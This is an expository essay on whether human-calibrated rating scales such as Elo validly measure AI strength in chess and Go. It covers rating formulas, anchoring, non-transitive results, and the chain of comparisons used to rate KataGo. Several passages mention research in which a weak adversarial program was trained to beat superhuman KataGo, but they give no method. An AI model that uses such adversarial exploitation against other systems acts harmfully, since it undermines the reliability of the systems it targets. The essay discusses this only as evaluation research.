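# Are human-calibrated rating scales such as Elo valid for measuring AI strength?

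## What an Elo rating claims and what would make the claim valid

The Elo rating system estimates the relative strength of players from the results of their games. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised it for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970, and organisers of many other games and sports now use versions of it. Each player's rating is a single number. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, and the ratings change as results come in.

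AI researchers adopted the system because a game ends in a result that nobody has to judge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls games a "clear and undisputed way to measure progress" and puts a beginner at about 800 on the chess scale, a mid-level player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. Chess programs, known as engines, have long been rated above any human. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, only 13 people have ever reached 2800 on FIDE's list, while engines exceed 3600.

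A rating such as 3600 is human-calibrated when its scale was set using the results of games between people. People usually take a program rated 2400 to be as strong as a professional, and one rated 3600 to be stronger than anyone who has ever played. Whether they are right depends on what the rating predicts and how the program got it.

### From results to ratings

Elo's formula gives the score that player A should expect against player B, where R_A and R_B are their ratings:

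E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A draw counts as half a point, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. The formula gives only this sum, so an expected score of 0.75 may mean that A wins three games in four and loses the fourth, or that A wins half the games and draws the rest.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
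| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so odds multiply along a chain of players. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 points above C, then A should score at 100 to 1 against C, even if the two have never met. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Log-odds add when odds multiply, so they call results that fit this pattern additive.

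After each game a player's rating moves in proportion to the gap between the actual score S_A (1, 0.5 or 0) and the expected one:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

The constant K limits how far one game can move a rating. FIDE (2023), in its rating regulations, sets K at 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, at 20 for most players below 2400, and at 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Suppose a player at 1600 meets a player at 1400, both with a K of 20. The favourite's expected score is 0.76. A win brings the favourite 4.8 points, a draw costs 5.2 and a loss costs 15.2, and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount the other way. A player whose rating is too high therefore loses points on average until the rating fits the results. (FIDE reads the expected score from a table that goes back to Elo's original assumption of a bell curve, which is why its figure for a 400-point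 gap is 0.92 and not 0.91.)

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, uses an equivalent formula. It gives each player a positive strength p and sets the chance that player i beats player j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing p as 10^(R/400) turns this into Elo's formula. Elo's method updates the ratings game by game, while the usual Bradley–Terry fit takes all the results at once and finds the strengths that make those results most probable. With these strengths, each player's predicted total score equals their actual total. One standard example has four teams and 22 games, in which two of the six possible pairings never occur. For those two, the fit still predicts that team D, with a strength of 2.27, would win about 69% of its games against team B, with a strength of 1.04, and that teams A and C would be nearly even.

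Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, treat Elo's updates as a running approximation to the Bradley–Terry fit. They prove that if the players and the frequency of each pairing stay constant, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero, and that this set is the best fit to the results. Updating ratings after each game suits people, who improve and decline, while fitting all the results at once suits a fixed version of a program, whose strength doesn't change.

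The formula also runs backwards. A player who scores S against an opponent of known rating has performed at

R = R_opponent + 400 × log10(S / (1 − S))

A program that scores 75% against a player rated 2000 gets a rating of 2191, and one that scores 50% gets 2000. The rating becomes more sensitive to each point as the score nears either extreme. In a 100-game match, going from 50 points to 51 adds about 7 rating points, while going from 98 to 99 adds about 122. At 100 out of 100, the formula divides by zero and gives no rating, so FIDE assigns a gap of 800 by convention. A program that wins every game is stronger than its opponents, but those games can't show by how much. Rating a very strong program therefore requires opponents that sometimes take points from it.

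### Why a scale needs an anchor

The Elo formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* explains that the American federation's figure of 1500 for an average club player was a free choice, and FIDE's regulations call the rating scale "an arbitrary one". Game results therefore determine only the gaps between players' ratings. Setting the ratings themselves requires an anchor, a player whose known rating serves as a reference for the others.

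If an anchor's rating is wrong, every rating based on it will be wrong too. *Learning to Play* can list 800, 1600 and 2400 as fixed levels of strength because chess federations have kept a large population of human players on a common scale for decades. A new program has no such history. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess engines written by AI coding agents, the same engine was rated about 300 points higher in one test set-up than in another with a different thinking time and anchor. Both anchors were weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, which has one setting for a target rating and another for a skill level. The researchers then tested skill levels against two engines with published ratings of 1820 and 2150, and found that level 10 played at about 2004, give or take 112 points, on their laptop. A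 faster machine would have raised the figure. They also found that the target settings of 2400 and 2600 were about 100 points apart in actual play, half the difference between the settings.

The published ratings in that study came from a list based on games between engines, so even the careful version measured strength relative to other engines. A rating is specific to a pool, meaning the set of players whose games determine the ratings and how often each pair meets. It has no fixed meaning outside that pool, and it doesn't reflect changes that affect every player equally. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that on Codeforces, a programming contest site with its own Elo-like system, nobody's rating moves if every contestant improves by the same amount.

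### How well the formula fits people

The Elo formula predicts results between human players fairly well, though less exactly than its two-decimal tables suggest. In *The Elo rating system*, the chess statistician Sonas (2011) compared the formula with 1.54 million FIDE games played between October 2007 and August 2010, nearly every game that counted for ratings in that period. The results followed the same S-shaped curve, but favourites scored less than the formula predicted. In the 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400 points, the stronger players scored 88.2%. Across the range, a gap of 60 points worked like a gap of 50. When Sonas shrank all gaps by that ratio and dropped a rule that counted any gap above 400 as 400, the curve matched the results closely.

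The stretching later got worse. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that over five years of games, players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68%, where the Elo table predicts 76%. Between 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as the ratings implied. Sonas mainly blames the rule for first ratings. Newcomers entered the list with ratings below their real strength and took points from established players, who were then slightly underrated and took points from their next opponents. FIDE accepted Sonas's proposed remedy, and its *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time increase for everyone rated between 1000 and 2000, effective 1 March 2024. Under the proposal, a player rated 1500 gained about 200 points. A program that was an even match for people rated 1500 in February 2024 was therefore an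 even match for people rated about 1700 in March, although the program had not changed.

Berg is less critical of the formula in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. He analysed 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more, the range in which Sonas also found smaller errors, and judges the formula largely accurate there. Its biggest fault was ignoring the advantage of playing white, which was worth about 35 points. Underdogs also did somewhat better than the formula predicts. But when Berg repeated the analysis on nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900, favourites did better than predicted. A 200-point gap therefore represents a smaller difference in results between two people than between two engines.

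A single number works as well as it does among chess players partly because they learn from the same books and from one another's games, so a better player tends to be better at most of what decides a game. Active players also meet many opponents, often near their own level, where a score is most informative. These games link almost everyone in the pool and soon start to change a wrong rating. But the curves that Sonas and Berg tested are averages over thousands or millions of games, so they would look much the same even if the formula failed completely for a few particular pairings.

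### Go and KataGo

The Elo scale comes from chess, but the most telling experiments on superhuman ratings come from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe from capture because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules that computer programs mostly use, each side's score is the number of its stones on the board plus the number of empty points they surround. White gets a small fixed compensation for moving second, and the higher score wins.

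Go players had ranks long before they had ratings. Amateur ranks run from around 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have separate ranks from 1 to 9 dan. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player receives at the start. Online servers and independent lists also calculate Elo-style ratings for Go players, and people use these ratings to place programs on a human scale.

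KataGo, first released by its developer David Wu in 2019, is one of the strongest Go programs and is open source. Its neural network, trained mainly on games the program played against itself, proposes moves in a given position and estimates who is winning. A search then tries sequences of moves and uses the network to assess the resulting positions. The number of positions the search examines before each move is called the number of visits. At one visit, KataGo more or less plays the network's proposals directly, and with thousands of visits it plays far better. A KataGo rating is therefore meaningful only for a specific network and number of visits, just as the Stockfish settings were meaningful only on a specific computer.

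### The five premises

In educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular use of a score. A mathematics test that is valid for placing pupils in next year's course may not be valid for judging their teacher. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this idea to machine learning. They argue that a measurement implies a broader conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, so anyone who draws the conclusion should define it, state the assumptions, collect evidence for and against them, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They discuss benchmarks with fixed test data, but the procedure doesn't depend on fixed data, so it can also be applied to a rating list.

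How much a rating has to prove depends on the use. Someone who only wants to put a set of programs in order asks rather little of it. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, compared several ranking methods on artificial data and on programs that play Atari video games. They found Elo a consistently reliable way to reduce errors in the ranking, in spite of its well-known failings in theory. That is good evidence for using Elo to rank programs. It does not touch the inference from "this system is rated R on a human scale" to "this system is as strong as a person rated R", which rests on five premises:

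1. One number per player predicts the results.
2. The link from the machine to the human ratings holds.
3. Average results speak for results against any opponent.
4. The opponents played stand for the opponents that matter.
5. The games or tasks test the same ability in people and in machines.

Evidence for one of these cannot replace evidence for another. A rating may come from a million games and a statistical model that fits them very well, and still provide no sound basis for comparing the AI with any human.

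The Elo formula assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength. If this assumption holds, the odds between any two players follow from their ratings, and a program's rating is all anyone needs to predict its results. The assumption fails outright when results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and to a lesser degree when they are transitive but not additive. Hamilton and colleagues prove that in either case ratings depend on who plays whom and how often, as well as on skill.

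The direct way to anchor a program to a human scale is to have it play many games against people with established ratings, under conditions that both sides would accept as normal. This hardly works for the strongest programs, because a program that wins every game gets no definite rating. They have to be rated through intermediate players, and the result is valid only if a point means the same at every step from the people to the program. Berg's comparison of people with engines is already a reason to check whether it does.

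Premise 3 concerns what an average score leaves out. A program that scores 99% against a large pool of players might lose one game in a hundred to each of them, or it might win every game against 99% of them and lose every game to the other 1%. Only in the first case could the program fairly be called stronger than any person. The average can mislead even more if an opponent can prepare. Tournament competitors try to beat the whole field, whereas an adversary, in AI research, is a player trained only to beat one particular opponent, called its victim. A rating could predict tournament results very well and still be no guide to games against an adversary. Researchers have beaten KataGo at superhuman settings using an adversary weaker than most amateur Go players.

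Even someone who cares only about average results needs to know which opponents produced them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give one sufficient condition for generalizing from an ordinary benchmark, which is that the test items are independent samples from the same distribution as the cases of interest. Rated opponents are seldom a random sample, since leading grandmasters mostly play one another and engines mostly play engines. The choice of opponents can even change a rating by itself. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games in weaker tournaments, where his strongest opponent was rated 2250. FIDE was still treating such opponents as if they were only 400 points weaker, so each win earned him 0.8 points. FIDE has since closed that loophole for top players, but the broader problem remains,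 because a program's average against other programs predicts its results against people or attackers only if they would test it in the same way.

The last premise would matter even if all the results were beyond dispute. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it relates to ability in the same way in every group that takes it, and they check for this before comparing groups, such as speakers of two languages, on one scale. There is some evidence that people and machines reach the same chess rating in different ways. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) compared human players with Stockfish, limited to searching one to five moves deep, at the same estimated rating, and found that the engine kept up more tension on the board by the study's measure. The study acknowledges that the ratings matched only roughly, and two grandmasters rated 2700 may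 also play very differently. A difference in style doesn't make the rating worse at forecasting chess results, but it is a problem when people read the rating as a measure of some wider ability, such as strategic understanding, that goes with a rating of 2700 in a person. *Learning to Play* warns that people see a machine do something that would require a human to be clever, and assume that it will do as well in other fields because a human would.

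Outside games, a human-calibrated scale also needs to specify which people it refers to. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled, who are often those easiest to recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators. A chess federation's rating list has a known membership, but it includes only people who chose to play rated chess, so a program's place on it is relative to those players.

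## When one number per player is enough: transitive, additive and non-transitive results

Whether one number per player can describe a set of results depends on a pattern in those results. The pattern is easiest to see in a table with a row and a column for each player. The entry P_ij is the score that player i can expect against player j, so P_ij and P_ji add up to 1. It helps to convert these probabilities to log-odds, here expressed in rating points:

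M_ij = 400 × log10(P_ij / P_ji)

An entry M_ij of +100 means that player i scores against player j as the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 100 points above j. For every pair, M_ji = −M_ij.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) distinguish two properties of such a table in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Results are transitive if, whenever i is the favourite against j and j is the favourite against k, i is also the favourite against k. They are additive, as the Elo formula assumes, if M_ij + M_jk = M_ik for any three players. Additive results are always transitive, since the sum of two positive numbers is positive, but transitive results need not be additive, because transitivity depends only on which player is the favourite and not on by how much.

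### Two ways for one number to fail

If one player always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, each wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other. In a round robin with the same number of games per pairing, all three finish with the same total, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal ratings. It then predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, when the true figure is always 0% or 100%. Playing more games would reduce the uncertainty in the ratings without correcting these predictions.

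Trained agents can form milder loops of this kind. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) describes three teams, picked from a population of ten, with non-transitive results. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against team B, and B won or drew 71.1% against team C.

A rating can also mislead even without a loop. Suppose A beats B in 51% of games and C in 51%, while B beats C in 99%. These results are transitive, with A first, B second and C third. But they are far from additive, because additive results would have A beating C about 99% of the time.

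| Pairing | Actual score | Log-odds in rating points | Score predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | +7 | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | +7 | 69% |
| B against C | 99% | +798 | 81% |

The last column comes from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to an equal round robin. The fit has to reproduce each player's total, which is 1.02 out of 2 for A, 1.48 for B and 0.50 for C. The only ratings that do so put B 120 points above A and A 136 points above C, so A comes second even though it beats both other players. All three predictions are off by about 18 percentage points, and the one for A against B makes B the favourite instead of A.

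*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves that, in general, the fit ranks players by their average score when every pairing is equally frequent. Here, B takes nearly every point from C, while A takes barely more than half the points from C.

The example belongs to a family that Bertrand and colleagues use to show that Elo can misrank players whose results are transitive. A beats both others with probability γ, and B beats C with probability δ. A's total expected score is 2γ and B's is 1 − γ + δ, so B gets the higher rating whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. With γ at 0.51, B must beat C more than 53% of the time to be rated above A, and with γ at 0.60, more than 80%. If A wins at least two-thirds of its games, B can't be rated higher, so Elo misranks A here only when A's edge over the others is small.

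A tournament organiser might not call this misranking, because B would collect the most points in a round robin and a rating that reflects this is a fair summary of average results. The rating becomes wrong when people read it as a forecast for A against B, or as a claim that the top-rated player beats the rest. Average results and head-to-head results give the same order under strong stochastic transitivity. This condition is stricter than transitivity because the better of two players must also do at least as well as the other against every third player. Tang and colleagues point out that Elo then recovers the true order, given enough games and equally frequent pairings. The example breaks the condition because B does much better than A against C.

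Without additivity, the ratings also depend on who plays whom. Hamilton and colleagues prove this using schedules in which exactly one chain of pairings connects any two players. The rating gap between two players is then the sum of the log-odds along the chain, and different chains give different sums. If B and C never meet in the example, A finishes 7 points above B. If A and B never meet, B finishes 791 points above A. The ratings converge under either schedule, with no sign that the other would have given a very different result.

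### Splitting a table into ratings and a remainder

The Hodge decomposition splits any table of log-odds into an additive part, which one number per player describes exactly, and a remainder. It takes three steps, shown here for the same three players.

1. Average each player's row, counting zero for the player against themselves. A gets (0 + 7 + 7) / 3, or about 5. B gets (−7 + 0 + 798) / 3, or about 264, and C gets about −268.
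2. Treat these averages as ratings and take their differences. This additive part has A 259 points below B, A 273 above C, and B 532 above C.
3. Subtract the additive part from the original table. The remainder has A 266 points above B, B 266 above C, and C 266 above A.

The remainder is a pure rock-paper-scissors pattern, although the original results contain no loop. A is really the favourite against B because the remainder's 266 points slightly outweigh the 259 by which the additive part favours B. (The averages put B further ahead than the Bradley–Terry fit did because they average log-odds, which gives the lopsided pairing more weight.)

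A table of results for 100 players has 4,950 pairings. The additive part, which the ratings describe, accounts for 99 independent numbers, and the remainder accounts for the other 4,851. If the remainder is small or has a simple structure, though, a few more numbers per player may be enough to describe it.

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues introduced in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), works this way. It keeps the additive part as an ordinary rating and describes the remainder with pairs of extra coordinates. If player i has coordinates u_i and v_i, each such pair adds this term to the log-odds of i beating j:

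u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j

Each player has a main rating plus one or more pairs of coordinates, which makes three numbers with one pair and five with two. One pair is enough to reproduce the whole table for A, B and C. The predictions are now right, but the main ratings still wrongly put B above A.

Bertrand and colleagues' disc decomposition leaves out the separate additive part and applies the same kind of term to the whole table. With one pair of coordinates, each player is a point on a plane. Player i is the favourite against j if j is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i about the origin. If all the points lie to one side of the origin, the players can be ranked in order. If the points surround the origin, some players form a cycle in which each is the favourite against the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a single pair of coordinates always gives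 one of these two patterns, apart from borderline cases, and that at most one pair in the decomposition can be transitive.

In the transitive case the coordinates have a natural meaning. With a suitable choice of axes every v is positive, and the log-odds of i beating j become

v_i × v_j × (s_i − s_j), where s = u / v

Bertrand and colleagues call s a player's strength and v the player's consistency. A more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Elo is the special case in which everyone is equally consistent. Using natural logarithms, one solution gives A, B and C strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.0132, 3.03 and 1.52. For B against C, multiplying the two consistencies by the difference in strength gives 3.03 × 1.52 × 1, or about 4.6, the log-odds of a 99% score. A is the strongest player but has almost no consistency, so A's games against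 B and C are both close to coin flips.

This ranks A, B and C correctly, but Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, show that it doesn't always work. In their counterexample, the results are transitive, but the transitive part of the disc decomposition puts the players in the wrong order. Multidimensional Elo can fail in the same way. In rare cases, transitive results split into two parts that are both non-transitive. These failures happen because the methods are fitted to the size of every entry in the table, with no requirement to keep the right favourite in each pairing.

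Vadori and Savani's remedy is to compress the winning margins before computing Elo ratings. They replace each margin x, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, with tanh(βx)/β. A large β makes all the margins nearly equal in size. In the example, the margins are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98, and setting β to 100 changes their ratio to 0.96 to 0.96 to 1. Elo ratings computed from the compressed margins put A first. They prove that a large enough β gives the right order for any transitive results without ties. One number per player is therefore always enough to rank transitive results, but it may not be the number that Elo's method produces. Predicting scores directly from rating gaps, as the Elo formula does, also requires the results to be additive.

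### What the extra numbers add on real data

Real results are not exactly additive. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including 11.6 million chess games from the website Lichess and 12.9 million Go games from an online server. For most datasets, they computed ratings from half the games and checked whether these ratings improved a model fitted to the other half. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the ratings should have added only noise. The tests rejected the model on all eight datasets. With millions of games, though, a test can detect departures too small to matter.

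They therefore also measured how well different methods predict each game from the games before it. Elo and its relatives Glicko and TrueSkill give each player one strength rating, and Glicko and TrueSkill also track how uncertain that rating is. They compared these three with a version of the disc method that has four pairs of coordinates. The loss in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693.

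| Data | Games per player | Loss, best one-strength method | Loss, several coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renju, a five-in-a-row board game | 50 | 0.600 | 0.611 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.631 | 0.639 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 39 | 0.569 | 0.583 |
| Go | 60 | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| Language models, compared by human voters | 23,157 | 0.660 | 0.661 |
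| Hearthstone, a card game, by type of deck | 4,626 | 0.689 | 0.685 |

Methods that give each player a single strength did better on seven of the eight datasets. The exception is the dataset in which the "players" are 27 types of card deck. The comparison slightly favours the simpler methods because it uses the best of three, but plain Elo alone still did better on five datasets.

Tang and colleagues explain the results by the amount of data. A method's total error combines the error that would remain even with the best possible parameters and the error from not knowing those parameters yet. Extra coordinates reduce the first part and increase the second. They prove that Elo's second part, averaged per game, shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the number of players divided by the number of games, even if the players change and the model is wrong. In their simulations with non-additive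 results, Elo did well when players had few games each, and richer models overtook it when games were plentiful.

So Elo's success on human ladders supports premise 1 less than it first appears to. It shows that a person's 50 or 100 games seldom provide enough data on individual match-ups to improve on a single number, but the match-ups may still matter. Programs can play one another thousands of times, so in a pool of programs it is practical to measure the match-up effects that a single number misses.

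With complete tables, the disc method can predict results much more accurately than Elo. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in various tables and had each method predict them. On an artificial table that mixed additive and rock-paper-scissors results equally, Elo's predictions were typically off by about 19 percentage points per pairing, compared with about 5 for the disc method with two pairs of coordinates. On results between human StarCraft players, the disc method needed a constraint to keep it from fitting noise, and its advantage over Elo was much smaller.

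They also looked for loops among strong human players in 4.7 million Lichess games between players rated at least 2400 and opponents rated at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main component of the results was fully transitive. StarCraft tournament results looked less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. Chess ratings thus seem to have a sound basis among strong players who meet often, at least in the main component of their results.

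### The spinning-top hypothesis

A rating is most useful for superhuman programs if non-transitivity fades as players get stronger. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that this happens in nearly every game people enjoy playing. They picture all of a game's possible strategies as a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the amount of non-transitivity at that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, widens in the middle and narrows again towards perfect play.

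The idea starts from the premise that a game worth playing has both a strong transitive element, so that practice improves results, and different styles that counter one another. Middling players have many such styles, each with its own weaknesses. As players improve, they fix these weaknesses and fewer styles remain. At the highest level, according to Czarnecki and colleagues, the result depends mostly on skill and little on style. There are also few ways to play at the lowest level, because losing to everybody takes consistent effort too.

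In chess and Go, a perfect player can't be part of a loop of wins. These games have no luck or hidden information, so a perfect strategy exists. A player who follows it can't lose a match in which the two players meet once with each colour, whereas every player in a loop loses to another. How much non-transitivity remains just below perfect play is an open question.

The success of self-play is further support. In chess and Go, programs trained by self-play have gone far beyond human level, even though a program that trains only against its latest version could learn to beat its predecessor while forgetting how to beat older versions. StarCraft needed more elaborate training. AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level, practised against a league of past versions and agents built to find its weaknesses. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search and imitation of good human play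 let a program start high up on the spinning top, where there are fewer styles for it to cycle through.

If the hypothesis is right, non-transitivity is mainly a problem among middling players. Among the strongest players, one who is better on average is better against nearly everyone, so a single number works best for the programs with the highest ratings. Premise 1 would then be safest for the programs that people claim are superhuman.

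### Evidence for the spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the bulge exists by constructing a large set of strategies, each with an identity number. Each player uses the opening moves to spell out their strategy's number. Both players then look up in a prepared table which of the two strategies should win, and play to produce that result. As long as the opening leaves both results possible, such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous loop. In Go, each player can spell out about 1,000 bits by filling half of the board in a chosen order, so the game contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are weak by any normal standard, so the proof shows that loops are plentiful in the middle but not how rare they are near the tip.

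Czarnecki and colleagues turned to experiments for that, using a measure of non-transitivity called Nash clustering. From a table of results, they find the mixture of players that no opponent can beat on average. The players in that mixture form the first cluster. The researchers remove them and repeat the procedure until nobody is left. Rock, paper and scissors all land in one cluster. A, B and C from the earlier example form three clusters of one, in the correct order, because how heavily B beats C doesn't affect the clustering. Large clusters therefore indicate many loops at that level of strength.

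The experiments covered eight small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. For each game, the researchers created about 1,000 agents by varying how far a search program looked ahead and which random choices it made, and they included agents that tried to lose. They also used the 900 agents in AlphaStar's league. In all nine cases, the clusters were largest at middling strength and small among the weakest and strongest agents. Some games invented for theoretical study did not show this pattern. In Blotto, where two players secretly divide their units among several fields, clusters kept growing with strength.

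This evidence is weaker at the tip because of how the researchers made the agents. Many of the search agents played at random whenever their search didn't reach the end of the game, so shallow searchers differed a great deal from one another. Deep searchers in a tiny game played nearly the same moves, and the researchers removed duplicates, so some narrowing was inevitable. One check avoids this problem by considering all the tic-tac-toe strategies that use a search of a given depth. The loop length guaranteed by the proof fell rapidly as the depth increased. But search can solve tic-tac-toe completely, and it is far from solving chess or 19-by-19 Go. The AlphaStar league comes from a full-sized game, but Czarnecki and colleagues caution that its shape reflects how the agents were trained as well as StarCraft itself.

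Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, sampled from more than a billion games between people on Lichess and a second chess server. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one player, and built a table of the average scores between bands. They then measured non-transitivity by cluster size and by the number of three-way loops. In every year from 2013 to 2020, both measures peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using a similar method.

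Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that these loops help to explain why many players get stuck at around 1500, where they would have to learn to handle a wide range of counter-strategies. It is hard to be sure, because they measured loops between rating bands rather than individual players, and people with opposite styles in the same band may cancel out in the average. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled the gap with the score that the Elo formula predicts, and scores that follow the formula can't form a loop. Gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, and the peak coincides with the most common ratings, so some of the narrowing may come from the missing data. The Lichess analysis by Bertrand and colleagues, which kept individual players separate, is better evidence that strong human chess is largely transitive.

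Applying the hypothesis to a particular program also requires knowing how close the program is to perfect play. A rating doesn't show this, because it measures only the distance to other players in the pool. A program rated 800 points above the best human may be close to perfect play or still far from it.

The hypothesis also allows some upsets. In its strict form, each player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one, but Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games are not so orderly. Their clusters meet a weaker condition, that a higher cluster as a whole does at least as well as a lower one, so if the higher cluster has several members, one of them may still lose to a much weaker player. Even in 3-by-3 Go, some of the strongest agents shared a cluster. An experiment can find a loop only if its sample includes every player in the loop. Most of the board-game agents came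 from general-purpose search, and none had been trained to defeat one particular strong opponent, as the adversary that beats KataGo was.

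## How machines are linked to human ratings through chains of comparison

People almost never win or draw against the best programs, so games against people can no longer determine a program's rating. In their FAQ, the Stockfish developers call rating the engine on a human scale "an almost impossible task", because a person would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. Rating programs was hard even before they surpassed people, because builders of early chess machines had few chances to test them against strong players. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes how these builders had to forecast their machines' skill on the human scale instead.

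A program that has not played humans is usually rated through a chain of comparisons. If program A has beaten professionals by a margin worth 300 rating points, and program B beats A by a margin worth 200, then B is rated 500 points above the professionals. This works if rating differences can be added and if A has the same network, hardware and thinking time in both matches.

Random errors also accumulate. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four links that are each uncertain by 50 points give a total that is uncertain by about 100. Systematic errors don't cancel at all, so if a one-point gap between programs reflects a smaller difference in strength than a one-point gap between people, the error grows with the length of the chain.

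### Why lopsided matches make weak links

For a match of N games without draws, in which one side scores S, the standard error of the rating gap is approximately

174 / √(N × S × (1 − S))

As S nears 0 or 1, the number under the root shrinks and the error grows.

| Score over 1,000 games | Rating gap | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −22 to 22 |
| 75% | 191 | 166 to 216 |
| 90% | 382 | 346 to 419 |
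| 99% | 798 | 690 to 930 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 900 to 1,840 |

A match that ends 99% to 1% needs about 25 times as many games as an even one to estimate the rating difference with the same precision. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which began rating chess programs in 1984, told readers in the mid-1990s that matches across a gap of more than 400 points were "meaningless". It recommended many games between opponents of similar strength.

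A second problem is that rare accidents distort measured ratings far more when the players are far apart in strength, and playing more games doesn't fix this. Suppose a program loses one in every hundred games it would otherwise have won, whoever the opponent is. In an even match, this lowers its measured rating by about 3 points. Against an opponent 1,200 points weaker, its score falls from 99.9% to 98.9%, and the measured gap shrinks to about 780 points.

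Converting a score into a rating can give odd-looking results even when the opponents are human. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) reports that the chess program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments at the same venue in Argentina. The grandmasters in the first had an average rating of 2445, and the field in the second was about 120 points weaker. The same score therefore gave Shredder a performance rating of 2740 in the first event and 2620 in the second. Shredder might have scored slightly more against the weaker field on another day, but ten games are too few to show such a small difference.

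### From ELF OpenGo to KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, needed a chain of comparisons to show that the versions of KataGo they attacked were superhuman. They used the scale of Go Ratings, an independent list of professionals' ratings, where the best human was then rated 3845. Their link to human ratings was ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals. They wanted to rate Latest, their name for the strongest KataGo network of the time.

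| Player | Basis for the link | Change | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, prototype, 80,000 visits | 20 wins in 20 games; assumed to win at least 90% against the best human | +400 | 4245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | Published comparison with the prototype | +150 | 4395 |
| Original KataGo, 80,000 visits | Slightly stronger than ELF's final version when both had 1,600 visits | 0 | 4395 |
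| Original KataGo, 1,600 visits | Extrapolation from ratings at other numbers of visits | −834 | 3561 |
| Latest, without search | 27 wins in 3,200 games against original KataGo at 1,600 visits | −823 | 2738 |
| Latest, 8 visits | Games between versions of KataGo | +325 | 3063 |
| Latest, 512 visits | The same, measured from Latest without search | +1,762 | 4500 |

Latest without search would be rated 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits, it would be rated 655 points above the best human, who should score about 2% against it.

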